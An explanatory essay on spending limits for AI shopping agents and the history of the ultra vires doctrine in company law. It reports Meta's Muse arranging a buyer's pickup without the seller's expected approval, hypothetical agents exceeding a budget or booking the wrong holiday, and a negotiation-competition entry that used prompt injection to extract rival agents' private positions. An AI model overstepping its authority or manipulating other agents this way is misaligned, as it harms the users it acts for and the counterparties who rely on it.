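# Spending Authority Limits for AI Agents and the Lessons of the Ultra Vires Doctrine

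## What does it mean for an AI agent to have authority to spend?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks, including purchases, without a person directing each step. Its user is the person or company it acts for, and its provider is the company that makes or runs it. A user who lets an agent use a bank card usually limits its spending, for example with a maximum price, a list of permitted shops, or a rule that a person must confirm the order.

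Someone with authority to buy for another person can do more than move money. They can put that person in debt, because the seller's contract is with that person and not with the go-between. Courts have dealt for centuries with go-betweens who exceed their authority, and they have also dealt with organisations that exceed theirs. One rule for organisations, the ultra vires ("beyond the powers") doctrine, was unusually severe. It made any act outside a company's stated purposes void from the start, so neither side could enforce it.

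### What AI agents may buy in late 2026

OpenAI calls its personal agents dots. A dot has its own computer, works through the apps that the user connects and carries on between conversations. Users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026 that opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, suggests what the company expects a dot to do with and without approval. A dot may notice a rise in the internet bill and look for a better deal without a prompt. If a television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, the dot checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but requests a refund only after the user approves.

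Payments go through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the steps. Once a card is saved in the wallet, the agent can prepare an order but cannot pay for it until the user has seen the items, the cost and which card will be charged, and has approved the purchase with a face or fingerprint check. The wallet keeps a record of what the user approved. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

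Meta's agent, Muse, which launched in the United States in September 2026, also needs its user's approval before it buys anything. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate for its user and keep working after the user closes the app, but that it checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Muse can pay through Link, a consumer wallet run by Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method the user has saved in the wallet; elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card "scoped to the approved purchase". Either way, the user approves the total in the chat. Meta kept the rule when Muse reached the UK in November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each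 purchase needs its own approval, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a card.

The rules are looser before checkout. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Muse can complete "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. People may disagree about which tasks those are. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, says that a standing message setting on Facebook Marketplace let Muse arrange for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building without his knowledge. Robb had expected another approval before any visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which retells a Guardian report. He was out, and the buyer left empty-handed after about 20 minutes. No money moved, but the case shows that an agent can make an arrangement that other people act on without reaching the step where the provider put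 the safeguard.

Companies have given AI agents more authority to spend than consumers have. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to settle more supplier deals than any human team could handle, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). These agents would be much less useful if a manager had to approve every deal.

Consumer agents are likely to follow. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" that they approve in advance. Visa and OpenAI had already described a similar scheme in June, with spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) adds that the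 companies also have in mind business invoices and coding agents that buy their own computing power. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, welcomes the change, arguing in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". This is an opinion, and Wagman also runs an AI company, but the providers are planning for the same change. Confirming each order largely limits what an agent can spend, so once users approve only the instruction, control over spending depends on what kind of limit they set and how they define it.

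### Four meanings of "limit"

When someone buys through someone else, lawyers distinguish three roles. The agent acts for the principal and has power to change the principal's legal position towards others. The third party, such as a seller or a bank, deals with the agent. An AI agent is not a person, so it fits the role of agent only by analogy, but the user and the seller are in much the same position as if a human assistant had placed the order. "The limit" on that order can mean any of four things.

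Authority to spend can mean capacity, the legal power of a person or body to do an act at all. An adult can make almost any lawful contract, but a public body such as a town council may have only the powers that a statute gives it. If those powers do not cover a contract, no instruction from the council's staff can supply the missing power. The ultra vires doctrine dealt with capacity, which no setting in an app can change.

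More often people mean actual authority, the power that the principal has in fact given the agent, expressly or by implication. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on the subject, ties it to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Actual authority can therefore extend beyond the literal instructions, so a person sent to buy a printer may normally buy the cable as well. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, argues that AI agents strain the doctrine when they make such inferences. A court can use shared habits and trade practice to judge whether a human assistant's inference was reasonable. An inference produced by a ranking model or a substitution rule is harder to judge, and harder to trace back to anything the user communicated.

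Sellers cannot see any of that, so the law also recognises apparent authority, which is the power that a third party reasonably believes the agent has because of something the principal said or did. An online shop may receive only an order from an agent that a known platform vouches for. FBT Gibbons lists what the shop might then rely on: a logged-in session, a valid token, a purchasing history, or a setting the user once chose. None of these necessarily proves that the user authorised this item at this price.

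Finally, the payment system limits what an agent can spend. A card ceiling or a single-use card works whether or not anyone has read the user's instructions. But Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that fraud systems may also flag and decline legitimate purchases that agents make with the new wallet. Some businesses, including Amazon and United Airlines, have moved to keep agents out altogether. Whether a payment goes through is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent had authority to make it.

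Suppose that the office manager of a town council tells an AI agent to reorder the usual toner and spend no more than $500. The usual cartridges are out of stock, so the agent orders a premium substitute from the council's regular supplier, with overnight delivery, for $640. The payment clears because the card has a ceiling of $2,000. The council has the power to buy toner, so the order is within the council's capacity. But it exceeds the agent's actual authority by $140, and the substitution may exceed that authority too. The supplier still has a fair argument that it could rely on the order, because it has filled orders of up to $1,000 from the same account for two years and the council has paid every bill without complaint.

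Small changes to the facts change the answers. If the agent buys $1,900 of cartridges for the council to resell at a profit, the payment still clears, but the council may have no power to trade in toner. If the agent orders the usual cartridges for $300 and a fraud filter wrongly flags the agent as a rogue bot, the payment fails even though the order was otherwise proper.

The software in which users set spending limits records only part of an agent's authority. It can store a price ceiling, a merchant list or a substitution preference, but FBT Gibbons warns against mistaking these permissions for legal authority, which also depends on what the user communicated and how much discretion the agent had. For example, a permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies is useful, but it doesn't specify whether the agent may change brands, try an unfamiliar seller, accept a bundled subscription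 or pay extra for faster delivery.

### Kinds of limit, and what a budget misses

Limits also differ in what they restrict. The simplest kind caps the amount an agent can spend, either per purchase or in total. An agent with a ceiling of $500 per order can still spend $1,200 by placing three orders of $400. A ceiling can also weaken the agent's position when it bargains, because a seller who learns the ceiling has little reason to ask for less. PYMNTS describes a competition, run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high-scoring entry used prompt injection (text written to make another model follow the writer's instructions) to get opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions.

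A counterparty limit restricts which sellers the agent may buy from, but not what it buys from them. A time limit sets when the agent may act and when its permission expires. Without an end date, a permission can remain in force long after the user has forgotten giving it.

Limits on price, payee and date appeal to engineers because a payment system can check all three at the moment of sale. Limits on purpose and contract terms are harder to check. A category such as "travel" or "office supplies" describes only roughly what the money is for. Even "the usual toner" could mean the last cartridge bought, the one bought most often or the employer's approved brand. Contract terms are the rest of the bargain, including whether the buyer can cancel, whether a subscription renews automatically and what the price includes. An ordinary card payment includes the amount and the payee, but not the refund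 policy.

Wagman gives an example that depends on this difference. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family ends up with the wrong holiday, even though the agent stayed within the budget, every payment was authorised, and every seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

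A tighter budget would have prevented none of this. A rule about travel dates would have caught the flights, provided that the software checked the travel date as well as the payment date. A rule about terms would have caught the missing bags, and Wagman suggests one for the tickets: "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The hotel is harder, because staying forty minutes from the beach may be a sensible saving for one family and ruin the week for another, and the user may not have realised that they needed to mention it. Wagman proposes that users record their priorities, and the trade-offs they would refuse, in the signed mandate, a digital record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. That would help with preferences people can state in advance, but she concedes that a signature can prove what the user authorised, not that the agent understood it.

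The holiday agent's three mistakes differ in law. If the user named the weekend, the agent had no actual authority to book another one. The hotel looks more like a poor choice within the discretion the user gave it, and FBT Gibbons says that a discretionary act does not fall outside authority merely because the agent had to use judgment. The difference determines whom the user can complain to. If the booking was within the agent's authority, the hotel has a binding contract and the user's complaint is against the agent's provider, if anyone. If it was outside, the hotel's contract is in doubt unless the agent had apparent authority. The bags could be within or outside the agent's authority, depending on what the user had said about luggage and what a reasonable buyer would take for granted.

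Someone loses money in each of these cases, and Wagman sees several parties who could bear the loss. The user may have been unclear, or the provider's model may have misunderstood the request. The seller's agent may have bargained the terms down, a platform may have influenced the choice by how it ordered the options, and the payment company carried out the transaction. Card dispute rights may help the family, but she thinks they do not clearly settle who bears the loss when the agent's judgment is at fault. She wants the rules to settle this in advance, for example based on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. FBT Gibbons expects that, if nobody can reconstruct how a broad instruction became a particular order, whoever was best placed to keep the record may bear the loss.

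An AI agent's authority to spend therefore raises two questions: how to limit it, and who pays when the agent exceeds the limit. The answers affect each other. A provider that bears the loss has a reason to build effective limits, and a seller that bears it has a reason to ask what the limits are before shipping the goods. A user who bears it may go back to approving every purchase by hand.

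## How did the ultra vires rule limit what a company could do?

Neither side could enforce an ultra vires contract, so the loss tended to fall on whoever had already delivered the goods, lent the money or done the work. This was often an outsider who had never read the company's purposes, although in the leading American case it was the company itself.

### Why early companies had limited purposes

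The Crown created some early companies by charter, and Parliament created others by passing an Act for a particular undertaking. Later statutes let people form a company by registering a few documents, but the founders still had to state what the company was for. Under Britain's Companies Act 1862, they did so in the objects clause, the part of the memorandum of association that lists the company's purposes.

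A company's stated purpose mattered to its investors and lenders. Someone who buys shares in a maker of railway carriages accepts the risks of that trade, but may not want the directors to put the money into gold mines. A lender also considers the company's business when deciding how much to lend. According to *From Ultra Vires to Agency* (1986), an article in the Malaya Law Review, limits on what a company could do were justified because they kept its assets from being wasted on unauthorised activities. Goldenberg (1975), in *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires*, a paper on reforming the law of Alberta, traces the doctrine to English judges of the early nineteenth century, who used it to protect investors and creditors.

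If a company makes a contract outside its permitted purposes, the law can treat the contract as void, or it can enforce the contract and punish the company or let shareholders sue the directors. English law took roughly the second approach to companies with a royal charter. Carpenter explains in *Should the Doctrine of Ultra Vires Be Discarded?* that a chartered company had the same capacity as a natural person, so its contracts were valid even when they went beyond the charter, though the Crown could respond by revoking the charter. But companies formed by or under a statute had only the powers that the statute gave them, and their contracts outside those powers were void. Carpenter found no sufficient reason for treating the two so differently. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, laid down the rule for statutory companies in 1875.

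### The Belgian railway

In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche*, the company had registered under the 1862 Act. Its objects, quoted in LawTeacher's *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (2018), allowed it to make, sell or hire out railway carriages, waggons and other railway equipment, carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", and trade in timber, coal, metals and other materials. Another clause required a special resolution, passed by a large majority of the shareholders' votes, before the company did anything beyond these objects.

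The company agreed to finance Hector Riche and his brother in building a railway from Antwerp to Tournai, but later backed out. When Riche sued for breach of contract, the company argued that it had never had the power to make the agreement.

The judges of the Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, split three to three, so an earlier judgment for Riche stood. Mr Justice Blackburn, who sided with Riche, started from the common law, under which corporations had a general power to make contracts. He accepted that the 1862 Act gave companies no power to contract beyond their memorandum, but he thought they already had that power and found nothing in the Act that took it away. In his view, the Act limited what the directors, or a majority of the shareholders, could impose on the minority.

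On Blackburn's reading, an objects clause works much like an instruction to an agent. Directors who make a contract outside the clause have wronged the shareholders, but the company still has the capacity to make it. The shareholders can therefore ratify the contract, meaning they adopt it afterwards even though the directors had no authority to make it.

The House of Lords disagreed. It heard the company's appeal in June 1875, according to ICLR's law report, *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company (Limited) and Hector Riche*. The Lords held that the objects clause fixed the company's capacity, its "ambit and extent of vitality and power" (quoted in Goldenberg). Financing a railway was outside the objects, so the contract was void and Riche could not enforce it. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, added that the shareholders could not have ratified it, even unanimously. Ratification supplies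 a permission that was missing at the time, so it works only where the principal could have given that permission then. On the Lords' view, Ashbury's shareholders could not have given it.

If the objects clause had limited only the directors' authority, Riche could have tried to prove that the shareholders knew of the contract and approved it. But because the clause limited the company's capacity, even their approval could not have helped him.

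Taken literally, the ruling would have paralysed companies. A carriage maker also has to rent a workshop, borrow money and hire clerks, and few founders would think to list all of that. Lawyers came to distinguish a company's objects, the business it exists to carry on, from its powers, what it must be able to do to carry on that business. In *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), Lord Selborne, who had sat in *Ashbury* five years earlier, said that courts should not strike down anything fairly "incidental to, or consequential upon" what the legislature had authorised, unless the legislature had expressly forbidden it. LawTeacher notes that this helped people who dealt with companies but still left them dependent on the objects clause. If their transaction was not listed there, they had to judge whether it was close enough to something that was.

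### The sleeping-car lease

American courts were less consistent than English ones. The fullest statement of the strict view is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891), a dispute between two companies that ran railway sleeping cars.

Central was formed in 1862 under Pennsylvania laws that allowed companies to manufacture listed kinds of goods, such as textiles, iron, paper and salt, for up to twenty years. Its stated purpose was to carry passengers in railway cars that it built and owned. In February 1870 an Act of the state legislature extended its life by 99 years and empowered it to make contracts for the "leasing or hiring and transfer" of its "railway cars and other personal property".

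Eight days later Central leased almost its entire business to Pullman, which ran sleeping cars in the West. Pullman took over 119 cars, contracts with sixteen railway companies and all of Central's patents. The lease was to last 99 years, and Central promised to stay out of the sleeping-car business during that time. In return Pullman would pay $264,000 a year.

Both companies kept to these terms for about fifteen years. Then they disagreed over whether Pullman could end the lease or pay a lower rent. Central sued for $198,000, nine months' rent, and Pullman replied that the lease had been void from the beginning because Central had no power to grant it.

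The 1870 Act expressly mentioned leasing, which seemed a good answer to that, but courts read an ambiguous grant of powers in the public's favour and against the company. Justice Gray, who wrote the opinion, took the Act to confirm only Central's existing practice of hiring out its cars in the ordinary course of business. The legislature had just extended the company's life by 99 years, and he reasoned that it could hardly have meant the company to stop trading the following week. He accepted that an ordinary manufacturer might have leased out all its property, but Central carried passengers and so owed the public a service it could not abandon by contract.

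Central also argued that, in fairness, the law should estop, or bar, Pullman from denying that the lease was valid, because Central had done everything it had promised and Pullman had had the use of the property for the whole period. Courts in some states accepted this kind of argument. The US Supreme Court rejected it because if Central had never had the power to make the contract, carrying it out could not create that power. Otherwise, a company could strengthen its claim to enforce a forbidden contract by doing more under it.

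The decision left open whether Central could recover anything outside the contract. Courts had long allowed claims for the return of property, or its value, after a void deal. The law implies a promise to give back what one has no right to keep, so the claimant doesn't need to rely on the contract. Central brought such a claim. In a ruling published by OpenJurist, the lower court found that both companies had believed the 1870 Act authorised the lease, and initially awarded Central $4,235,044. The court valued the company at $2,552,000, based on its share price in 1870, and added interest from 1885.

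In *Pullman's Palace Car Company v. Central Transportation Company* (1898), the US Supreme Court cut the award to $727,846.50 plus interest, allowing $710,846.50 for the cars and their equipment and $17,000 for cash that Central had handed over. The Court reasoned that a share price also reflects hopes of future profit and confidence in the managers, which Pullman could not return. The railway contracts and the patents had expired by 1885, and the rent had already paid for their use. Central got nothing for the loss of its business, because that claim would have depended on the void lease. Two justices dissented, including Justice White, who thought the larger sum correct.

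Central kept the $3,960,000 in rent that Pullman had paid before the quarrel. But the sum it recovered, excluding interest, was less than three years' rent, and the lease had had 84 years left.

Central might have done better in other courts. The US Supreme Court acknowledged that New York's highest court had allowed a company to recover rent on a void lease where the tenant had had the use of the property. According to Carpenter, many state courts took the view that a corporation has general powers but must not use them beyond its charter. In those courts, a defendant who had benefited from a contract that the other side had fully performed could not use ultra vires as a defense. If neither side had performed, almost all of those courts refused to enforce the contract. Even the courts that declared such contracts void made exceptions. For example, they upheld a company's title to property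 it had taken as security for a loan, although it had no power to take it. Carpenter quotes another writer, Judge Thompson, who thought the law was in "hopeless and inextricable confusion".

### Constructive notice and the coke supplier

Courts applied constructive notice, the rule that treats a person as knowing what a public document says, whether or not they have read it. A company had to file its memorandum and its articles of association (its internal rules) with a public registrar, where anyone could read them. The law therefore treated everyone who dealt with the company as having read them, so an outsider whose contract fell outside the objects could not plead ignorance. An English judgment that Tax Management India reproduces describes this as "well established".

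Constructive notice also blocked outsiders' arguments from apparent authority. Such authority depends on a third party's reasonable belief, and it is hard to call a belief reasonable if it contradicts a document that the law treats the third party as having read. Outsiders could not use constructive notice in their own favour either. Lord Justice Sargant described it as a negative doctrine that operates against the person who has not inquired.

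The rule could leave an ordinary supplier unpaid, as it did in *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953). Goldenberg recounts that the company's objects allowed it to make gowns, but it moved into veneered panels and built a factory for them. Another firm supplied the factory with coke, a fuel made from coal, without knowing that the panel business was outside the company's objects. The court held that the supplier had constructive notice of the memorandum, and therefore notice that the transaction was ultra vires. The contract was void and the supplier could not claim the price.

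The supplier had done nothing unusual. To protect itself, it would have had to look up the customer's memorandum before selling it fuel, compare the objects with what the factory was making, and refuse the order. Few suppliers would do that for a load of coke, and checking could easily cost more than the profit on the sale.

Strictly, the court didn't need constructive notice to reach this result. Goldenberg cites another scholar, Getz, for the point that if a company has no capacity to make a contract, the other side's knowledge makes no difference. The English Court of Appeal later took the same view in *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel*, where Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson, as quoted by legalguide.ie, said that a transaction beyond a company's capacity is "wholly void" whether or not the third party had notice. Constructive notice made the result look less harsh, because it let a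 court say that the supplier should have known better. But for the supplier to be paid, the law had to stop treating the objects clause as a limit on capacity as well as abolish constructive notice.

### Limits that outsiders could ignore

A company's documents also contain rules about how it takes decisions. They may require a board meeting, two signatures or a shareholders' vote before the company borrows. English courts treated outsiders much better when a company broke these rules than when it acted ultra vires.

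In *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), a company's constitution let the directors borrow money if the shareholders passed a resolution allowing it. The bank lent the company money, and the company later argued, unsuccessfully, that the shareholders had never passed a proper resolution. Anyone reading the constitution would have learned that the directors could borrow with the shareholders' approval, and the court held that the bank could assume the directors had obtained it. Lawyers call this the indoor management rule, because it spares outsiders from investigating a company's internal affairs.

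The rule is consistent with constructive notice. An outsider had to know what was on the public register, which showed that the directors needed a resolution but not whether the shareholders had held the vote. Only people inside the company could easily find that out. The judgment that Tax Management India reproduces mentions a similar case, in which the Federated European Bank had to honour a guarantee signed by the chairman of its board.

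The US Supreme Court made the same distinction in the sleeping-car case. A company acting within its general powers could not escape a contract because it had missed a formality, since it might in fact have complied with the formality. But following formalities could not have given Central the power to lease away its whole business. If Ashbury's objects had included financing railways, and its directors had merely skipped a required vote, Riche would probably have won.

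A loan to a company could be safe or worthless depending on which part of the company's documents the directors had broken, even if the lender was equally careful and honest in both cases.

### Whom the rule protected

Judges gave three reasons for the strict rule, which the US Supreme Court listed in 1891. First, people who deal with a company must take notice of the legal limits on its powers. Second, shareholders should not have to bear risks they never agreed to take. Third, and "above all", the public has an interest in companies staying within the powers the law gives them. English writers added a fourth reason, which was to protect creditors.

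Shareholders are the group most likely to have benefited from the rule. Ashbury's shareholders had invested in a carriage maker, and the ruling spared them from paying damages over a railway in Belgium. But the rule could also void a contract that shareholders wanted to keep. Central's shareholders lost a lease under which the tenant owed $264,000 a year, because a court held that their company had exceeded its powers. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have saved the lease. A rule that merely let shareholders object to unauthorised deals would have protected Ashbury's investors without hurting Central's.

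Creditors did worse. Goldenberg found that a bank that lent to a gown maker had no way to enforce the rule that was supposed to keep its money in the gown business. A Canadian court had held in 1884 that a company's property is not a trust fund for its general creditors, and another court held that directors do not owe their duties to creditors. A lender therefore could not step in when the company began making panels. At most, it might recover more if the company later became insolvent and the court rejected the claims of those who had supplied the panel business. That gain would come at the expense of the suppliers, who were also creditors and may have been just as innocent.

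Goldenberg thought most of the injustice fell on creditors like the coke supplier, whose own contracts were ultra vires. Sellers of land could suffer too. In a 1966 Manitoba case, a society got out of an agreement to buy land because it had no capacity to own any. Courts were less tolerant of borrowers who used the rule to escape their debts. When borrowers in Alberta argued that their lender had no power to lend, the court held that it would be "inequitable and unjust" to let them avoid repaying on that ground.

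The interests of shareholders and outsiders also conflicted. According to LawTeacher, Lord Parker pointed this out in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). A narrow objects clause protects shareholders by restricting what the directors can do with their money, while a wide one protects people who deal with the company because their contracts are more likely to fall within it. No wording could satisfy both groups as long as the same clause controlled the directors and determined whether outsiders had a contract.

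The duty to take notice rested on the assumption that a careful reader could tell where a company's powers ended. The decided cases make that doubtful. Central and Pullman were substantial companies with a recent Act of the legislature to consult, and both apparently misread it. Six appeal judges had split evenly over whether Ashbury's contract was void. Goldenberg likewise objects that even people who had read the documents acted at their own risk when they decided whether a transaction came within them. A coke merchant who had gone to the registry would also have needed a lawyer's opinion, which might have been wrong.

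The public interest is harder to assess, because the state had other ways to defend it. Central's lawyer argued that if the company had neglected its public duties, only Pennsylvania could complain, by bringing proceedings to take away its charter. Carpenter reports that some American courts agreed that only the state could object. Under the strict rule, the other party to the contract could object, and would usually do so only when the deal had become inconvenient. Pullman objected after fifteen years. As the court said in 1891, the lease had been intended to prevent competition between the two companies, but Central later complained that the affair had left it unable to go back into business. Striking down the lease relieved Pullman of the rent but seems to have done little to restore competition.

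## Why was the rule dropped for companies and kept for public bodies?

By the time Parliament weakened the ultra vires rule for companies, their lawyers had been drafting documents to avoid it for most of a century. The rule invalidated only contracts outside a company's objects clause. The company's founders wrote that clause themselves, so the obvious precaution was to make it long.

### How drafting emptied the rule

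Parliament had expected founders to describe their business in a paragraph or two. According to Goldenberg, lawyers instead listed every trade the company might take up, and added powers such as borrowing and lending as if they were trades. Judges responded by looking for the main object, usually in the opening paragraphs, and reading the rest as ways of achieving it. In *Re German Date Coffee* (1882) the main object was to make coffee from dates under a German patent. When the company failed to get the patent, shareholders persuaded the court to wind it up.

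Draftsmen then added a clause under which each paragraph stated a separate object and none limited another. The House of Lords considered such a clause in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates had underwritten an oil company's share issue, promising to take any shares that other investors did not buy. Its name did not suggest this kind of business, but one of its many objects covered dealing in shares, and the last clause made each object independent. The Lords held that the underwriting was within the company's capacity. In the court below, Lord Justice Warrington had doubted that the public could understand such a document, and wondered whether the registrar could have refused it. But the registrar had accepted it, and the certificate of incorporation was conclusive evidence that the company had met the statute's requirements.

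Another kind of clause left the scope of the business to the directors. Bell Houses, a housebuilder, sued City Wall Properties for a fee for introducing it to a source of finance. City Wall argued that finding finance for other companies was outside Bell Houses' objects. But the objects included any business that the directors believed the company could carry on advantageously in connection with its general business. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal held that an honest belief was enough and that it did not matter "how mistaken the directors may be". Lord Justice Danckwerts saw nothing unfair to the shareholders, who had bought their shares on those terms. Goldenberg reports that a year later a court in British Columbia upheld a similar clause for a business unconnected with the company's existing one.

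A clause like Bell Houses' let a majority of the board authorize at an ordinary meeting what even a unanimous shareholder vote could not authorize under *Ashbury*.

Commentators disagreed about how much shareholders had lost. Thompson, whom Goldenberg cites, argued that investors paid little attention to objects clauses and that directors would rarely abandon a profitable trade. Getz answered that directors could do harm without abandoning it, since losses on a speculative sideline could ruin the profitable business too. Outsiders gained from wide clauses only if the company's lawyer had drafted one, and 35 years after *Cotman* the coke supplier in *Re Jon Beauforte* still went unpaid.

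The courts also narrowed the rule. In *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel* (1986), Rolled Steel had guaranteed another company's debt to British Steel and gained nothing from it. One of its directors, Mr Shenkman, benefited because he had personally guaranteed money that the other company owed. Because of this interest, he should not have counted towards the quorum when the board approved the guarantee, and British Steel knew of the irregularity. The trial judge held that the guarantee was ultra vires and void.

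The Court of Appeal upheld the result but rejected the reasoning. Rolled Steel's constitution allowed it to give guarantees, so this one was within its capacity even though the directors had given it for an improper purpose. British Steel could not enforce the guarantee because it had notice that the directors were misusing their authority. An outsider without notice could have enforced it, and the shareholders could have ratified it unanimously. After the judgment, the ultra vires rule covered only acts that a company had no power to do. Misuse of a power that the company did have became a matter of authority, and the outcome depended on whether the other side had notice.

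### Reform in stages

The Cohen committee, which reviewed British company law in 1945, proposed giving companies the same powers as an individual when dealing with outsiders. The objects clause would still have governed relations between a company and its shareholders. Parliament adopted only a lesser recommendation, letting companies change their objects for certain purposes by special resolution without going to court. Goldenberg also faulted the committee's plan for not addressing constructive notice.

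The Jenkins committee, which reported in 1962, wanted to keep the rule, partly because it feared that removing the limits on companies' powers would also remove the limits on their directors' powers. But it recommended that contracts made in good faith should stand and that outsiders should no longer have constructive notice. Under its proposal, even an outsider who had read the objects clause could have enforced a contract if they had acted reasonably and were willing to perform their own side. Thompson accused the committee of paying lip service to a protection that investors and creditors neither wanted nor needed.

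Parliament finally acted when Britain joined the European Economic Community. A European directive of 1968 required member states to hold companies to contracts outside their objects, but allowed an exception where the other party knew, or must have known, that the contract was outside those objects. A company could not prove this knowledge merely by having published its constitution. Section 9 of the European Communities Act 1972 put the directive's rule into British law from January 1973. It protected anyone who dealt in good faith with a company in a transaction "decided on by the directors".

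Goldenberg lists the new questions that wording raised. It was unclear whether someone who received a gift was "dealing" with the company, or whether the section covered a transaction that the board had delegated to one employee. Good faith was not a general requirement of English contract law, so its meaning was uncertain. One commentator expected "pernickety liquidators, clever counsel and pessimistic judges" to make the most of the section. The section also helped only the outsider, so if a company sued on a contract outside its objects, the other side could still plead ultra vires, as City Wall had done.

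The Companies Act 1985 restated section 9, and the Companies Act 1989 replaced it with broader protection. From February 1991, nobody could challenge a company's act on the ground that its memorandum limited its capacity. Shareholders could still go to court to stop an act outside the company's objects before the company had committed itself, and they could now ratify such an act afterwards by special resolution.

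### From a limit on the company to a duty on its directors

The Companies Act 2006, which governs British companies today, went further. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them, so most new companies need no objects clause. Under section 39, a restriction in the constitution cannot make a company's act invalid for lack of capacity. This protects both the company and the outsider, whether or not the outsider knew of the restriction.

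Removing the limits on a company's capacity would not have been enough to protect outsiders, because a company acts through people, and a restriction on its objects also restricts what its directors may do. A supplier's contract could have been within the company's capacity but outside the directors' authority. Section 40 therefore treats the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to bind it, as free of any limit in the constitution, which for this purpose includes shareholders' resolutions and agreements.

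Section 40 protects anyone who deals with the company in good faith. It defines dealing to include any "transaction or other act", which seems wide enough to cover a gift. The outsider has no duty to ask about limits on the directors' powers. Courts presume good faith unless someone proves otherwise, and knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not bad faith by itself. Bad faith requires something worse as well, such as helping the directors cheat the company, but the Act does not define what counts.

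This test is very different from the one in *Rolled Steel*, where British Steel lost because it had notice. One reason to protect even someone who knew of the limit is that, if knowledge were enough to defeat a claim, companies would have a reason to send their constitutions to every supplier, and suppliers would again have to work out whether those constitutions allowed each order.

Section 41 gives insiders less protection. It lets the company set the transaction aside if the other party is a director of the company or of its holding company, or someone connected with such a director. Suppose a company's articles forbid it to buy land and the directors buy a warehouse anyway. The contract binds the company if the seller is a stranger acting in good faith, but the company can cancel it if the seller is a director's wife. She and the directors who authorised the purchase must also hand over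 any gain and make good the company's loss, although she escapes that liability if she shows she did not know the directors were exceeding their powers. The company loses its right to cancel if it affirms the purchase, if the property can no longer be returned, or if an innocent buyer has since acquired rights in it.

The Act does not explain the distinction. An obvious reason is that a director can easily find out what the articles allow and can influence whether the company obeys them, while a coke merchant who supplies the company can do neither.

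The limit survives as an instruction to the directors. Section 171 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires them to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. The government's explanatory notes to the Act link this duty to the change in section 39, under which restricted objects limit the directors' powers and no longer the company's capacity. A director who breaks the restriction may have to compensate the company. A shareholder can also ask a court to stop the directors, but only until the company has taken on a legal obligation to the outsider.

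If the *Jon Beauforte* facts arose now, the company would have to pay the coke supplier and could claim its loss from the directors who had moved it out of the gown business. Mr Justice Blackburn had read the 1862 Act in much the same way when he sided with Riche. If the directors cannot pay, the shareholders bear the loss, but they chose the directors and could have dismissed them.

### Delaware's three exceptions

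Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest US companies, reached a similar position. FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* reproduces section 124 of the state's corporation law, under which lack of capacity or power does not make a company's act or transfer of property invalid. Three parties can still rely on that lack of capacity or power. A stockholder can sue to stop an unauthorised act, the company can claim its loss from the officer or director responsible, and the state's Attorney General can seek to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company.

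The stockholder's action can go further than its British counterpart because it can undo a contract that the company has already signed. The court may set the contract aside if all the parties to it are before the court and doing so would be fair in the court's view. It may also compensate either side for its loss, but not for expected profits. Goldenberg found the same rule in the Model Business Corporation Act, which more than half of the states had used as a template by 1975. Goldenberg also quotes Professor Ballantine's objection that a company that regretted a bargain could find a friendly shareholder to sue, and the other side would lose its profit. North Carolina addressed this objection by requiring shareholders to prove that they were not colluding with the company's officials.

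Timing matters a great deal under section 124 because a stockholder can raise a company's lack of power only to stop an act. In *SEPTA v Volgenau* (2012), a Pennsylvania public transport authority held shares in a company whose charter promised equal payments to every holder of the same class of stock. In a merger, the alleged controlling stockholder exchanged some of his shares for a stake in the continuing business, a choice the other holders did not get. The authority asked the court to invalidate the merger after it had closed. The court refused because the authority had not tried to stop the merger, but it allowed the claim that the directors had breached their duties by approving a merger that violated the charter.

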